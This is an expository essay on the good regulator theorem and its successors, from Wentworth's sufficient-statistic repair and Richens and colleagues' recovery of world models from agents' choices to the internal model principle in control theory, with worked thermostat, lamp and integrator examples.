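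Even "homomorphism", in Ashby's 1956 sense, is too strong. Suppose the best action for his five-state machine is P in states *a*, *b* and *c*, and Q in *d* and *e*. The regulator's action is a function of the machine's state, as the theorem requires. But this is the grouping that left an observer unable to predict what follows P. Someone who watched only the regulator could not predict this either, so its actions are not a simplified working copy of the machine. The theorem could not have guaranteed such a copy, because it does not involve time.

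The stronger word fits the original table of three states. Each state has its own action, so if the system cycles through its states, the regulator's actions go through a matching cycle. This happens when every difference between states calls for a different action. Conant and Ashby had something like this in mind, but they did not prove that it is the usual case.

Many readers have relied on the stronger version. Thobani lists researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics who cite the theorem as proof that a good controller needs an internal model, including one who was writing advice for new graduate students in robotics. The psychologist Martin Seligman and colleagues also appealed to the theorem in a 2013 argument about the brain, about which Conant and Ashby had drawn their own bold corollary. Seligman and colleagues had in mind an internal representation that lets people form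 expectations and simulate possible futures, but a function from states to actions does neither.

### What the paper is still good for

Some readers think the theorem hardly needed proving, and "trivial" is a fair description of it once its assumptions are clear. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, written by a student at the university where Conant and Ashby had worked, reports how a friend and a teacher in electrical engineering responded to questions about the internal model principle, a related result in control theory. Neither recognised the name, and after an explanation the teacher said that the result was trivial, which was probably why nobody knew it. Two people are a small sample, and the internal model principle has stronger assumptions and a stronger conclusion than the theorem of 1970.

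The paper can also be read more generously, as the start of a line of research. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which seeks to define "world model" in AI, treats the idea of defining a model by isomorphism as an important reference point and calls the original paper's spirit inspirational. It also warns that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings. This seems right, because few real regulators know the exact state of what they regulate and even fewer are optimal.

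The physicist James Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, reads Conant and Ashby's paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies how much structure and memory a process has. He sees current research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics, and stresses that chaos and self-organisation make complex systems inherently hard to predict and design. On this reading, Conant and Ashby were right to ask how a regulator's structure depends on that of its system, and later mathematics offers better tools for answering. This is a good reason to read the paper, though it doesn't strengthen the 1970 proof.

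### What a thermostat models

Recent papers still use the thermostat to illustrate the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) states that a good regulator must contain a model of its system, and that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". The paper is arguing that having such a model doesn't make something conscious, and this conclusion would stand even if the thermostat had no model. But the example is a good test of what the theorem implies about an actual device.

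A thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is below 20°C and off otherwise is a model of the room by the 1970 definition, because its action is a function of the room's temperature. The function distinguishes only between temperatures below 20°C and all others.

To avoid constant switching, most real thermostats use two temperature limits, for example turning the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. At 20°C the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so the action is not a function of temperature alone. It is a function of temperature and the heater's present condition together. As with Ashby's pendulum, whether the device passes the test depends on which variables we include in the system.

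The theorem did not establish any of this, because it applies only to optimal regulators and an ordinary thermostat is not one. A thermostat acts only after an error occurs, so some variation in temperature remains. By the entropy criterion, it is a worse regulator than an unheated cellar that stays at 8°C all year. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* counts its own thermostat as good if it keeps the temperature between 19°C and 25°C, a more sensible standard that the thermostat can fully meet and the cellar fails.

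A thermostat contains a reading of the present temperature, perhaps in the bend of a metal strip, which is different from a prediction of the future temperature. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), which also takes the theorem to mean that a regulator must contain a good approximation of its system, distinguishes the thermometer from the thermostat and adds that a model can't just be a copy. The comparison counts against that interpretation of the theorem. A thermometer follows the temperature much more closely than a thermostat's two settings do, but it doesn't regulate anything. Its reading is also a function of the room's state, so it would pass the same test for being a model.

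The thermostat has no information about the thickness of the walls, the weather or the power of the heater. The same device can work in a stone cottage and in a modern flat, and it will still work with a heater twice as powerful. But its designer did assume that turning the heating on makes the room warmer. If an installer connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake, it will make a cold room colder.

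*The Algorithmic Regulator* counts this fact as part of "a very compressed model", along with the room's slowness to warm up and the steadiness of the target temperature. The paper's test is whether knowing the regulator's program would shorten the shortest possible description of the room and its surroundings. This is stricter than defining a model as a function from states to actions, because a constant putter would not shorten the description of a golf course. The paper asserts that the thermostat passes this test but does not calculate by how much. A program as short as a thermostat's can share only a few bits of information with anything else, and differences of roughly that size don't count under the definition.

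The fact on which the thermostat depends is easy to obtain, whether or not one calls it a model. An installer who doesn't know whether a sealed unit heats or cools can switch it on and read a thermometer.

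## What a regulator must retain when it sees only part of a system

The 1970 theorem assumes a regulator that can respond to the system's exact state, which most real regulators can't do. John Wentworth both criticised and repaired the theorem in a 2021 blog post. He gave the regulator a signal that may be incomplete or wrong, and asked what it must keep from the signal to act as well as possible. A regulator with one fixed goal may need to keep very little, while one that learns its goal later may need to keep everything the signal reveals about the system.

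### Probabilities in place of the state

In Wentworth's version, the system is in some state S, but the regulator sees only a signal X and chooses an action R. The state and the action together lead to an outcome. Wentworth also replaced entropy with expected utility, the average score of the outcomes, so the regulator can find the best action for each signal separately.

If the signal is *x*, the expected score of an action *r* is

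P(*s*₁|*x*) *u*(*r*, *s*₁) + P(*s*₂|*x*) *u*(*r*, *s*₂) + …,

where P(*s*|*x*) is the probability of state *s* given the signal, and *u*(*r*, *s*) is the average score for taking action *r* in state *s*. The signal affects the result only through these probabilities, which statisticians call the posterior distribution. If two signals give the same probabilities, an action that is best after one is also best after the other. The regulator therefore loses nothing if it works out the probabilities and forgets the signal. If the signal reveals the state exactly, the action can again be a function of the state, as in the original theorem.

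Suppose a sealed machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A lamp shows green for sound and red for faulty, and it is right 80% of the time. An operator takes two readings, whose errors are independent, and then runs the machine or leaves it off. Running a sound machine earns 10 points, running a faulty one loses 20, and leaving it off earns nothing. After two green readings, the probability of a fault is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%.

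| Readings | How often | Probability of a fault | Best action if a fault costs 20 | Best action if a fault costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 34% | 6% | run | run |
| green, red | 16% | 50% | stop | run |
| red, green | 16% | 50% | stop | run |
| red, red | 34% | 94% | stop | stop |

The operator can forget which reading came first, because a green and a red in either order leave the probability of a fault at 50%. If a fault always loses 20 points, running the machine is worthwhile only when that probability is below a third, so the operator needs to remember only whether both readings were green. An operator who remembers just that they were not both green can still make the best choice without knowing whether the probability is 50% or 94%.

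### A goal that arrives late

Now suppose the operator takes the readings in the morning and learns only in the afternoon whether the penalty for a fault is 20 points or 5. If the penalty is 5, it is worth running the machine after one green and one red, because the expected score is 2.5 points. After two reds, it is still better to stop.

Between morning and afternoon, the operator now has to remember which of three cases applies, one for each probability in the table. Any three distinct labels will do. A full record of the readings would also be enough, but it includes their order, which is useless. On average, the full record contains 1.90 bits of information and the three cases contain 1.58 bits. With a fixed cost of 20, the operator needed only 0.92 bits.

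Wentworth proved a general version of this result. It has four main conditions:

- The regulator gets the highest possible expected score.
- Information arrives in two parts, and the regulator has to store whatever it will need from the signal until the later information arrives.
- It stores as little information as it can while still acting optimally.
- The later information determines how outcomes are scored. Whenever two signals give different probabilities for the system's states, at least one of the possible scoring rules calls for different actions after them.

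The scores must depend on the signal only through the system's state. In Wentworth's calculation, the later information is not evidence about that state. To simplify the proof, he also assumed that there is only one optimal policy.

If two signals give the same probabilities, they pose the same problem under every scoring rule, so a regulator with the smallest possible memory stores them in the same way. If they give different probabilities, they require different actions under some scoring rule. A regulator that stored both in the same way couldn't match the action to the signal, so it wouldn't be optimal. This proves that the contents of the smallest optimal memory match the probabilities one to one.

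The variety of goals a regulator may face forces it to keep the information needed to calculate the probabilities. The limit on storage only prevents it from keeping more than that. With unlimited memory, it could store the whole signal, from which they could still be calculated.

This makes the fourth condition the hardest to meet. A set of goals that is varied enough for one sensor may not be varied enough for a better one. Suppose the operator takes three readings. The probability of a fault is then 1.5%, 20%, 80% or 98.5%, depending on how many readings are red. Running the machine is worthwhile below one third if a fault loses 20 points, and below two thirds if it loses 5. Both thresholds lie between 20% and 80%, so the operator has to remember only whether most of the readings were red. If a fault could also lose 90 points, the operator would have to distinguish 1.5% from 20% as well,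 because running the machine would then be worthwhile only below 10%.

The theorem also requires exact optimality. In the example with two readings, if both costs are equally likely, the best operator averages 3.35 points a day. One who remembers only whether both readings were green averages 2.95. Many people would accept a 12% loss in exchange for a simpler memory, but the theorem doesn't apply to a regulator that makes this trade.

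The regulator also stores less than the word "model" may suggest. The operator's three labels concern whether the machine is faulty now, not how it works, and the score for each action in each state was given from the start. Someone with a real black box would also have to learn what the actions do.

### Is the repair trivial?

Wentworth's theorem is that a regulator with limited storage and varied goals has to keep a minimal sufficient statistic for the system's state. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that preserves all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. It is *minimal* if it can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic, so it contains nothing superfluous. For the lamp, the number of red readings is a minimal sufficient statistic for whether the machine is faulty.

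*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* calls such a result an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem, according to which the posterior distribution is the smallest summary that keeps everything relevant. The post adds that when the scoring rule is fixed, the regulator has to model only the score. For example, an operator who always loses 20 points for a fault could store the expected score of running the machine (8.2, –5 or –18.2 points) and nothing about faults themselves. A commenter on the post, evidently Wentworth, fully endorses this view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorses it for his own version.

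The criticism is largely fair. The fourth condition requires every difference in the probabilities to matter for some decision, so it is unsurprising that an optimal regulator has to preserve them all. But the conditions are still informative, because they show when a regulator can do without this knowledge. Most simple control devices have one permanent goal and therefore don't satisfy the conditions.

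Wentworth left open whether an imperfectly informed regulator that minimises entropy would also base its actions on the posterior distribution. With entropy, the best response to one signal can depend on the others, as in the train example. Harwood answered this question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof follows the 1970 lemma, but compares whole distributions of outcomes instead of single outcomes. If the regulator chooses at random between two actions after some signal, the overall distribution is a mixture of the two that would result from always taking one action or the other. A mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the pure choices must have lower entropy than the mixture.

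For example, suppose a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, a sensor is right 80% of the time, and the regulator can flip the state or leave it alone. The regulator leaves the state alone when the sensor shows 0. If it always flips the state when the sensor shows 1, the final state has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If it never flips the state, the entropy is 1 bit. If it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip when the sensor shows 1, the entropy is 0.93 bits, which is more than the average of the other two, 0.86.

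A similar argument applies when two signals give the same probabilities for the system's states. If the regulator responds to them with different actions, either using one of those actions for both would reduce the entropy, or the difference has no effect and is needless complexity. Harwood's version also allows outcomes to be partly random.

Harwood stresses that the theorem concerns only the relationship between the regulator's inputs and outputs, so one regulator might calculate the probabilities while another looks up its action in a table. When a reader asked for a practical example, Harwood replied that the theorem describes a toy model and is of interest for the theory of agents. The reader thought it "pretty useless, period". An engineer could reasonably agree, since the theorem doesn't cover feedback over time or how a regulator learns.

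### Reading an environment from an agent's choices

Wentworth and Harwood both start with known probabilities and ask what the best regulator does with them. More recently, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) showed how to recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that can be given many different goals. If the agent is competent enough at long sequences of tasks, the paper proves, an outsider can estimate how its environment works by asking it what it would do.

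The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a probability that does not change over time. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can reach every state from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps such as "eventually reach this state" or "reach that state next", or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

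The agent's maximum failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent, a shortfall known as *regret*. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The same limit applies to every goal up to depth *n*.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem gives a method for estimating P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

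√( 2P(1 – P) / ((*n* – 1)(1 – δ)) ).

The method uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The agent must press the button in state *s* ten times. Its first action, before any presses, is to turn left to bet that it will reach *s′* at most *k* times, or right to bet that it will reach *s′* more than *k* times. If the true probability is 0.3, the agent has a 65% chance of reaching *s′* three or fewer times, but only a 38% chance of reaching it two or fewer times. A perfect agent therefore turns right when *k* is 2 and left when *k* is 3. The tester raises *k* from zero, sees the agent switch from right to left at 3, and estimates the probability as three in ten.

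A less competent agent may switch at the wrong place, within limits. If δ is 0.5, it may choose a bet with as little as half the best chance of success. In this example, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the tester's estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

Deeper goals allow more attempts, which make the estimate more accurate. With *n* = 101, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. A hundred times as many steps would reduce this bound by a factor of ten. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same bound of 0.075 only if it maintains that rate for goals about nine times as deep.

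The bound is less reassuring for rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, then with the same depth and failure rate the error may be almost five times the probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent doesn't have to learn some rare transitions. Someone studying a generally competent agent may therefore learn nothing from it about an uncommon but disastrous event.

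### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues examined whether this was only a weakness of the proof by studying an agent that is perfect at goals about the next state but has no guaranteed ability at longer goals. They proved that nobody can work out even a rough limit on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

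A short-sighted agent needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. It will choose a treatment that cures 60% of patients over one that cures 50%, and it will make the same choice if the figures are 6% and 5%. For their proof, Richens and colleagues used the extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

Besides the number of steps, it matters whether the tester can vary what counts as success. In the ten-press goal, the tester does this by changing *k*, much as the changing cost of a fault varied the operator's problem. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) does it without long sequences by using *threshold bets*, in which the agent chooses between betting on a prediction and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the prediction to a 60% lottery, but not to a 70%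 lottery, puts the prediction's probability between 60% and 70%. So the theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents partly because its class of goals includes no such lotteries over a single step.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices and calculated the mean error relative to the true probabilities.

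| Maximum depth of goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The estimates still improved as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests good average performance may be enough in practice. But deeper goals could not make up for poor training. An agent trained on 500 steps yielded hardly more information at depth 600 than at depth 50, presumably because it contained little more.

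These errors are larger than they may look. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over all combinations of state, action and next state. For any state and action, the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Guessing zero every time would therefore give a mean error of 0.05, and at depth 50 the method does better than this only for agents trained for about 5,000 steps or more. If the average instead covers only transitions that can happen, guessing zero would give an error of at least 0.2, and the results look much better.

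The agents also had explicit models, planning with transition probabilities they had estimated from training. The recovery method had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that a tester can use an agent's choices alone to recover a model that is known to be there. It doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent built without a model must contain the same information.

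Here too, the agent "contains" a model only in a limited sense. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine an approximate model, but they say this doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy their theorem. Their result is still much stronger than the 1970 theorem, because the recovered model predicts what each action will do.

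An agent can know what all its actions do and still lack some causal knowledge. Suppose the state includes the pressure and the flow in a pipe, which change together. The agent can know how every action affects both without knowing whether the pressure drives the flow or the reverse. It needs to know this if somebody may alter the pipe. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that, in such cases, an agent that performs well across a family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises their theorem.

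### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for agents with δ below one half. This method needs the limit because an agent that settles every bet by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and the tester can learn nothing from its choices. Below the limit, the tester looks for the point at which the agent's preferred bet changes. The error bound is looser than in the 2025 theorem. With 50 attempts, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, it rises from 0.075 to 0.12.

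Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. The bet on three successes in ten presses covers 120 different orders of successes and failures. Instead, the tester can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the true probability of success is 0.3, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). The point at which the agent changes its choice gives an estimate of the probability, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

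The assumption of full observability is harder to remove. Under it, the agent knows when it has reached the state where it must press the button, and the agent and tester describe the world in the same terms. When the agent sees only part of the state, several hidden states may look the same to it, and its chances of success become averages over those states.

Cifuentes proved that the theorem holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the attempts without noticing. It only needs intelligence to choose the right bet at the start, which requires knowing the probability. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. A penalty for slowness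 might also make the theorem false. The result is correct, but it tells us little about regulators that work from partial information, because someone still has to judge success using states the regulator can't see.

Nayebi instead defined goals by what the agent observes. In his basic bets, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. Suppose an event is 80% likely after one history and 20% likely after another, and the agent sees the same thing at the end of both. If the agent's memory is also the same after both, it must bet with the same probabilities each time. Nayebi shows that its regret on this bet will then average at least 37.5%. An agent with lower regret must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

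This is close to Wentworth's result, but it doesn't require perfect performance. It also replaces a guarantee for every goal with an average over goals, which is easier to satisfy. The information an agent must keep still depends on the bets it faces. An even-odds bet reveals only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not, so an agent might bet perfectly without distinguishing 60% from 90%. Threshold bets reveal the probability more precisely. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05, and with an average regret of 1% it is at most 0.15.

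In all these results except Wentworth's, the agent is told its goal directly, and the tester learns about the world by changing the goal and watching how the agent responds. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that is never told which task or environment it faces and has only its own history as evidence, so its memory must contain whatever it needs to know about the world. This agent's position is closer to that of someone dealing with Ashby's black box.

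### Competence as an assumption about a black box

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine, but these theorems concern an agent known to be competent. Its choices have to fit the environment, so an outsider can use them to learn about that environment. The tester needs to see only the agent's first action in each task, and doesn't need to inspect its internal workings or let it finish. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 50 attempts in each bet, a tester who searched efficiently for the switching points would need about 12,000 questions.

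Richens and colleagues see this as a way for people to learn from capable agents in environments people don't yet understand. They also describe a variant for agents with false beliefs, in which the same method recovers the agent's own picture of the world, accurate or not, as long as its choices fit that picture. In the original version, an agent that knows a great deal but plans badly may reveal less than it knows.

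The other assumptions exclude some of the hardest black boxes. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible changes such as a mine exploding or a treatment permanently changing a patient. The probabilities are fixed and the agent sees the whole state, so no hidden clock can alter the environment after a million steps. If there were such a clock, an agent could perform perfectly until it ran out, and an observer could infer from the agent's choices only how the environment had behaved before then.

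Richens and colleagues argue that competence is a better starting point than an assumption that agents have models, because people can measure competence. But a tester who doesn't understand the environment can only put an upper limit on the failure rate δ, because δ compares the agent with the best possible one, and the tester can't calculate how well that agent would do. If the agent achieves a certain goal 60% of the time, for example, δ is at most 0.4 for that goal. The most informative bets are close to even, so with many attempts even a perfect agent wins only slightly more than half of them. Its measured success could then prove only that δ is a little below one half, which is where the guarantee for agents that randomise stops holding.

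The tester also can't try every goal, and success at some goals doesn't prove success at the rest. Competence therefore plays the same role as the known limit on the number of states in Moore's ninth theorem. It makes a black box much easier to interpret, but the evidence for it must come partly from outside the record.

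## The internal model principle in control theory

Control engineers call a regulator a controller. According to the internal model principle, a controller that completely removes a persistent disturbance, and continues to do so when the system changes slightly, must contain a part that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved this for linear systems in the mid-1970s. The principle requires a model of the source of the disturbance, whereas the good regulator theorem of 1970 is about the system being regulated.

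### Removing a constant disturbance

Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and the temperature somebody wants. Suppose it changes at the rate

*x*′ = –*x* + *u* + *d*,

where *u* is the heating or cooling from the controller and *d* is a disturbance, such as heat from an oven. The term –*x* is the room's own tendency to return to the desired temperature. If the oven stays on with *d* = 1 and nobody controls the room, *x* settles at 1.

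A *proportional* controller responds in proportion to the present error. With a gain of 9, *u* = –9*x*, so *x*′ = –10*x* + 1 and the error settles at 0.1. It can't settle at zero, because with no error the controller would supply no cooling and the oven would warm the room again.

An *integral* controller keeps a running total of past errors, *m*, and cools the room by that amount. In symbols, *m*′ = *x* and *u* = –*m*. The total stops changing only when *x* is zero, so if the room's temperature settles, it settles with no error. At that point *m* is 1, so the cooling exactly cancels the oven's heat.

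This controller is slow. If *x* and *m* are both zero when the oven comes on, the error rises to about 0.55, and it takes ten units of time to fall to about 0.005. Engineers often combine the two kinds of control. With *u* = –9*x* – *m* and *m*′ = 25*x*, the error never exceeds 0.074 and still goes to zero.

When the error is zero, the running total obeys *m*′ = 0, so it keeps its current value. The oven's heat obeys the same equation, *d*′ = 0. The integrator can therefore generate any constant signal, and in this sense it copies the source of the disturbance.

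The integral controller contains no copy of the room. Suppose the room returns to the desired temperature twice as fast and the cooler is three times as powerful, so that *x*′ = –2*x* + 3*u* + *d*. The same controller still leaves no error, although *m* now settles at 1/3. The controller stores the correction that cancels the disturbance, which may differ from the size of the disturbance itself.

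### An oscillating disturbance

Now suppose the oven's heat rises and falls as *d* = sin *t*. An integrator can't generate this signal, but a controller with two stored numbers can:

*p*′ = *q* + *x*, *q*′ = –*p*, *u* = –*p*.

When *x* is zero, *p* follows a sine wave of the right frequency indefinitely. Any error changes the size and timing of this wave until it cancels the disturbance. The table shows the long-run error, which for the oscillating disturbance is the amplitude of the error wave.

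| Controller | Constant disturbance, *d* = 1 | Oscillating disturbance, *d* = sin *t* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.71 |
| proportional, gain 9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| integrator alone | 0 | 1 |
| oscillator alone | 1 | 0 |

The integrator alone does worse than no control against the oscillating disturbance, because its running total lags the error by a quarter of a cycle. The oscillator alone doesn't help against a constant disturbance either, so a controller that has to remove both disturbances needs both parts.

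The controller's wave must also have the same frequency as the disturbance. If the disturbance oscillates 10% faster, an error of about 0.23 remains permanently, compared with 0.67 without control.

### What the theorem assumes

Bin, Huang and colleagues review the history of the principle in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (2022). They quote Francis and Wonham's conclusion that the controller must use feedback of the regulated variable, and that the feedback path must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Exogenous signals come from outside the system and include both disturbances and targets that the system has to follow.

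"Reduplicated" means that each regulated quantity needs its own copy. Suppose a single integrator adds up the errors in a room's temperature and humidity. The integrator's output stops changing when one error is +1 and the other is –1, so it may leave both uncorrected. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) extends this result to infinite-dimensional linear systems. A controller that keeps such a system stable achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains all the required copies.

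The theorem requires the controller to keep succeeding when the system changes slightly. Without this condition, a controller could measure the oven's heat directly and set *u* = –*d*, which would bring the error to zero without an integrator. But if the cooler were 10% weaker than expected, an error of 0.1 would remain. An integrator would keep increasing *m* until it reached 1.11 and the error was gone.

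The theorem also requires the error to vanish completely. A proportional controller with a gain of 99 and no internal model leaves an error of only 0.01, so someone who can tolerate a small error may not need a model. The drawback, as Wonham points out in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), is that feedback alone needs high gain to reduce the error.

High gain is not always possible. Suppose the temperature sensor and the cooler each respond as slowly as the room does. A proportional gain above 8 then produces growing oscillations, so proportional control cannot reduce the error below about 0.11. An integrator that adds up errors at half the original rate, *m*′ = 0.5*x*, remains stable and leaves no error.

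The designer must know the class of disturbances, though not their size or timing. Engineers describe the class by an *exosystem*, an imaginary machine whose possible outputs are those disturbances. For constant disturbances, the exosystem is *d*′ = 0. The disturbances must also persist, because if the oven cools down, the room will return to the desired temperature without a controller. If every change in the disturbance is unpredictable, no internal machine can generate the right corrections in advance.

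Finally, the system must be linear and its equations must not change over time. If the cooler's power keeps varying with the mains voltage, the correction needed for a constant disturbance varies too, and an integrator will always lag slightly behind it.

### Why error control can end with no error

Conant and Ashby wrote that the success of error-controlled regulation "can only be partial", but an integrator can eventually remove an error completely. Both claims can be true because the internal model principle concerns only the long run, while Conant and Ashby counted all variation in the outcome, including what occurs while the controller is still correcting the error.

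That variation is unavoidable. The integrator's final setting is the sum of all past errors, so for *m* to reach 1, the area under the graph of the error must be 1. In the combined controller, where *m*′ = 25*x*, the area is 1/25. A higher gain makes the area smaller but never zero, because the integrator increases the cooling only while the room is too warm.

This happens once if the oven stays on, and again whenever somebody turns the oven up or down. In the earlier example of a room that receives a random push every minute, the controller never catches up, so Conant and Ashby's claim is also true in the long run.

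Conant and Ashby's preference for sensing the cause of a disturbance is better justified for speed than for accuracy. A controller that measures an oven's heat can respond before the room warms, but its accuracy depends on correct calibration. An integrator can remove any error this controller leaves.

### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, copying the source of the disturbance may not be enough. Suppose the disturbance enters the room's equation as *d*², with *d* = sin *t*. Since sin² *t* = (1 – cos 2*t*)/2, the controller has to cancel a constant and a wave of twice the original frequency. An oscillator at the original frequency would not help. The controller must be able to generate the necessary correction, which depends on the system as well as on the source.

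According to Bin and colleagues, Alberto Isidori and Christopher Byrnes gave a general formulation of the nonlinear problem in 1990, but their design method assumed an accurate model of the system. Jie Huang and Ching-Fang Lin then realised that the internal model had to reproduce a nonlinear function of the outside signals. This is manageable when the function is a polynomial, as in the example with *d*², because a sine wave then produces only a limited number of new frequencies. Later work covered larger ranges of starting conditions and used adaptive methods for signal sources that are not fully known.

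*The Algorithmic Regulator* notes that the linear theorem still has no complete nonlinear counterpart with the same guarantees. Nonlinear versions need further assumptions about the system's structure. The one-sentence version of the principle can therefore mislead people who apply it to a brain or an economy, because it leaves out which theorem they are relying on.

### Inferring an integrator from behaviour

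Francis and Wonham's result requires a controller that is separate from the system it regulates, and regulation that survives every small change. Biologists often can't identify a separate controller inside a cell, and they can't easily test whether the cell's regulation meets the second requirement. In 2003 Eduardo Sontag proved a version that avoids both requirements. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* considers a system whose output always returns to zero under a given class of input signals. If the output also reacts to sudden changes in the input, then under some technical conditions the system must contain a part that can generate all the signals in that class. The rest of the system affects this part only through the output.

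The reaction to sudden changes is essential, because a gauge stuck at zero also "returns" to zero under every input but contains no model.

In the linear case, ordinary algebra reveals the internal model. Engineers write rates of change by multiplying by a symbol *s*, and running totals by dividing by it. For the room with the integral controller, the error and the disturbance then satisfy

*x* = *s* *d* / (*s*² + *s* + 1).

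The *s* in the numerator means that only changes in *d* have an effect, so the error caused by a constant disturbance dies away. The same equation can be rearranged as

(*s* + 1)*x* = *d* – *x*/*s*.

The left-hand side describes the room, and *x*/*s* is the running total of the error. Someone who knew only how the error responds to disturbances could therefore infer the controller's integrator. As with Ashby's tables, this does not reveal what the integrator is made of, and the theorem identifies it only up to a change of variables.

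Sontag's example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards certain chemicals. When the concentration of such a chemical rises and stays high, the signalling activity that controls the bacterium's motors changes and then returns to its usual level. The model Sontag examines has separate variables for free and bound receptors. Their total changes at a rate equal to the difference between receptor activity and its usual level, so the total acts as an integrator even though no single component does. Sontag acknowledges that the theorem wasn't needed to find this integrator, because the equations were already known. The theorem is more useful for rejecting proposed models that lack an integrator.

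Sontag's conditions are demanding for nonlinear systems, and the theorem requires exact adaptation. A cell whose activity returns almost to its usual level might be using something closer to high-gain proportional control. Measurements may be too imprecise to distinguish this from exact adaptation.

### The principle as belief updating

Wonham reduced the principle to a version that uses only sets and functions. It assumes that while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. It also assumes that the sequence of controller states distinguishes the possible states of the source, and that in the long run each state of the source determines the states of the system and the controller.

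If two states of the source corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from then on in both cases. The second assumption rules this out, so each source state must have its own controller state. When the source moves from one state to another, the controller must move between the corresponding states.

One reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, a blog post about this version, suggested that the theorem assumes its own conclusion. Someone replied that this "sounds about right", but that the assumptions are supposed to hold naturally in working controllers. The criticism is fair for this part of Wonham's argument. In a second part, Wonham uses the requirement that regulation continue to work under a rich enough range of changes to derive the controller's independence, which makes the result less circular.

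Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine these assumptions one at a time. Their definition of a model is close to Ashby's homomorphism, since it can merge states but preserves the pattern of change. They first prove that when regulation is perfect, the controller models the whole arrangement of environment, system and controller. To conclude that it models the environment alone, they must also assume that the environment's state determines everything else. They find this assumption hard to justify in practice.

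A stable linear system meets this requirement because the effects of its starting conditions die away. In the room, the oven's heat determines the final values of *x* and *m*. But suppose the cooler could remain at either of two power settings, one three times as strong as the other. The same oven heat could then lead to *m* = 1 or *m* = 1/3, so *m* would also depend on the cooler's setting.

Baltieri and colleagues also show that we can interpret a model of this kind as a set of beliefs. Suppose an environment cycles through six states, numbered 0 to 5, and states 3, 4 and 5 produce the same disturbances as states 0, 1 and 2, respectively. A controller with three states can cancel these disturbances. When the controller is in its state 1, we can interpret it as believing that the environment is in state 1 or 4. At the next step, the belief becomes that the environment is in state 2 or 5.

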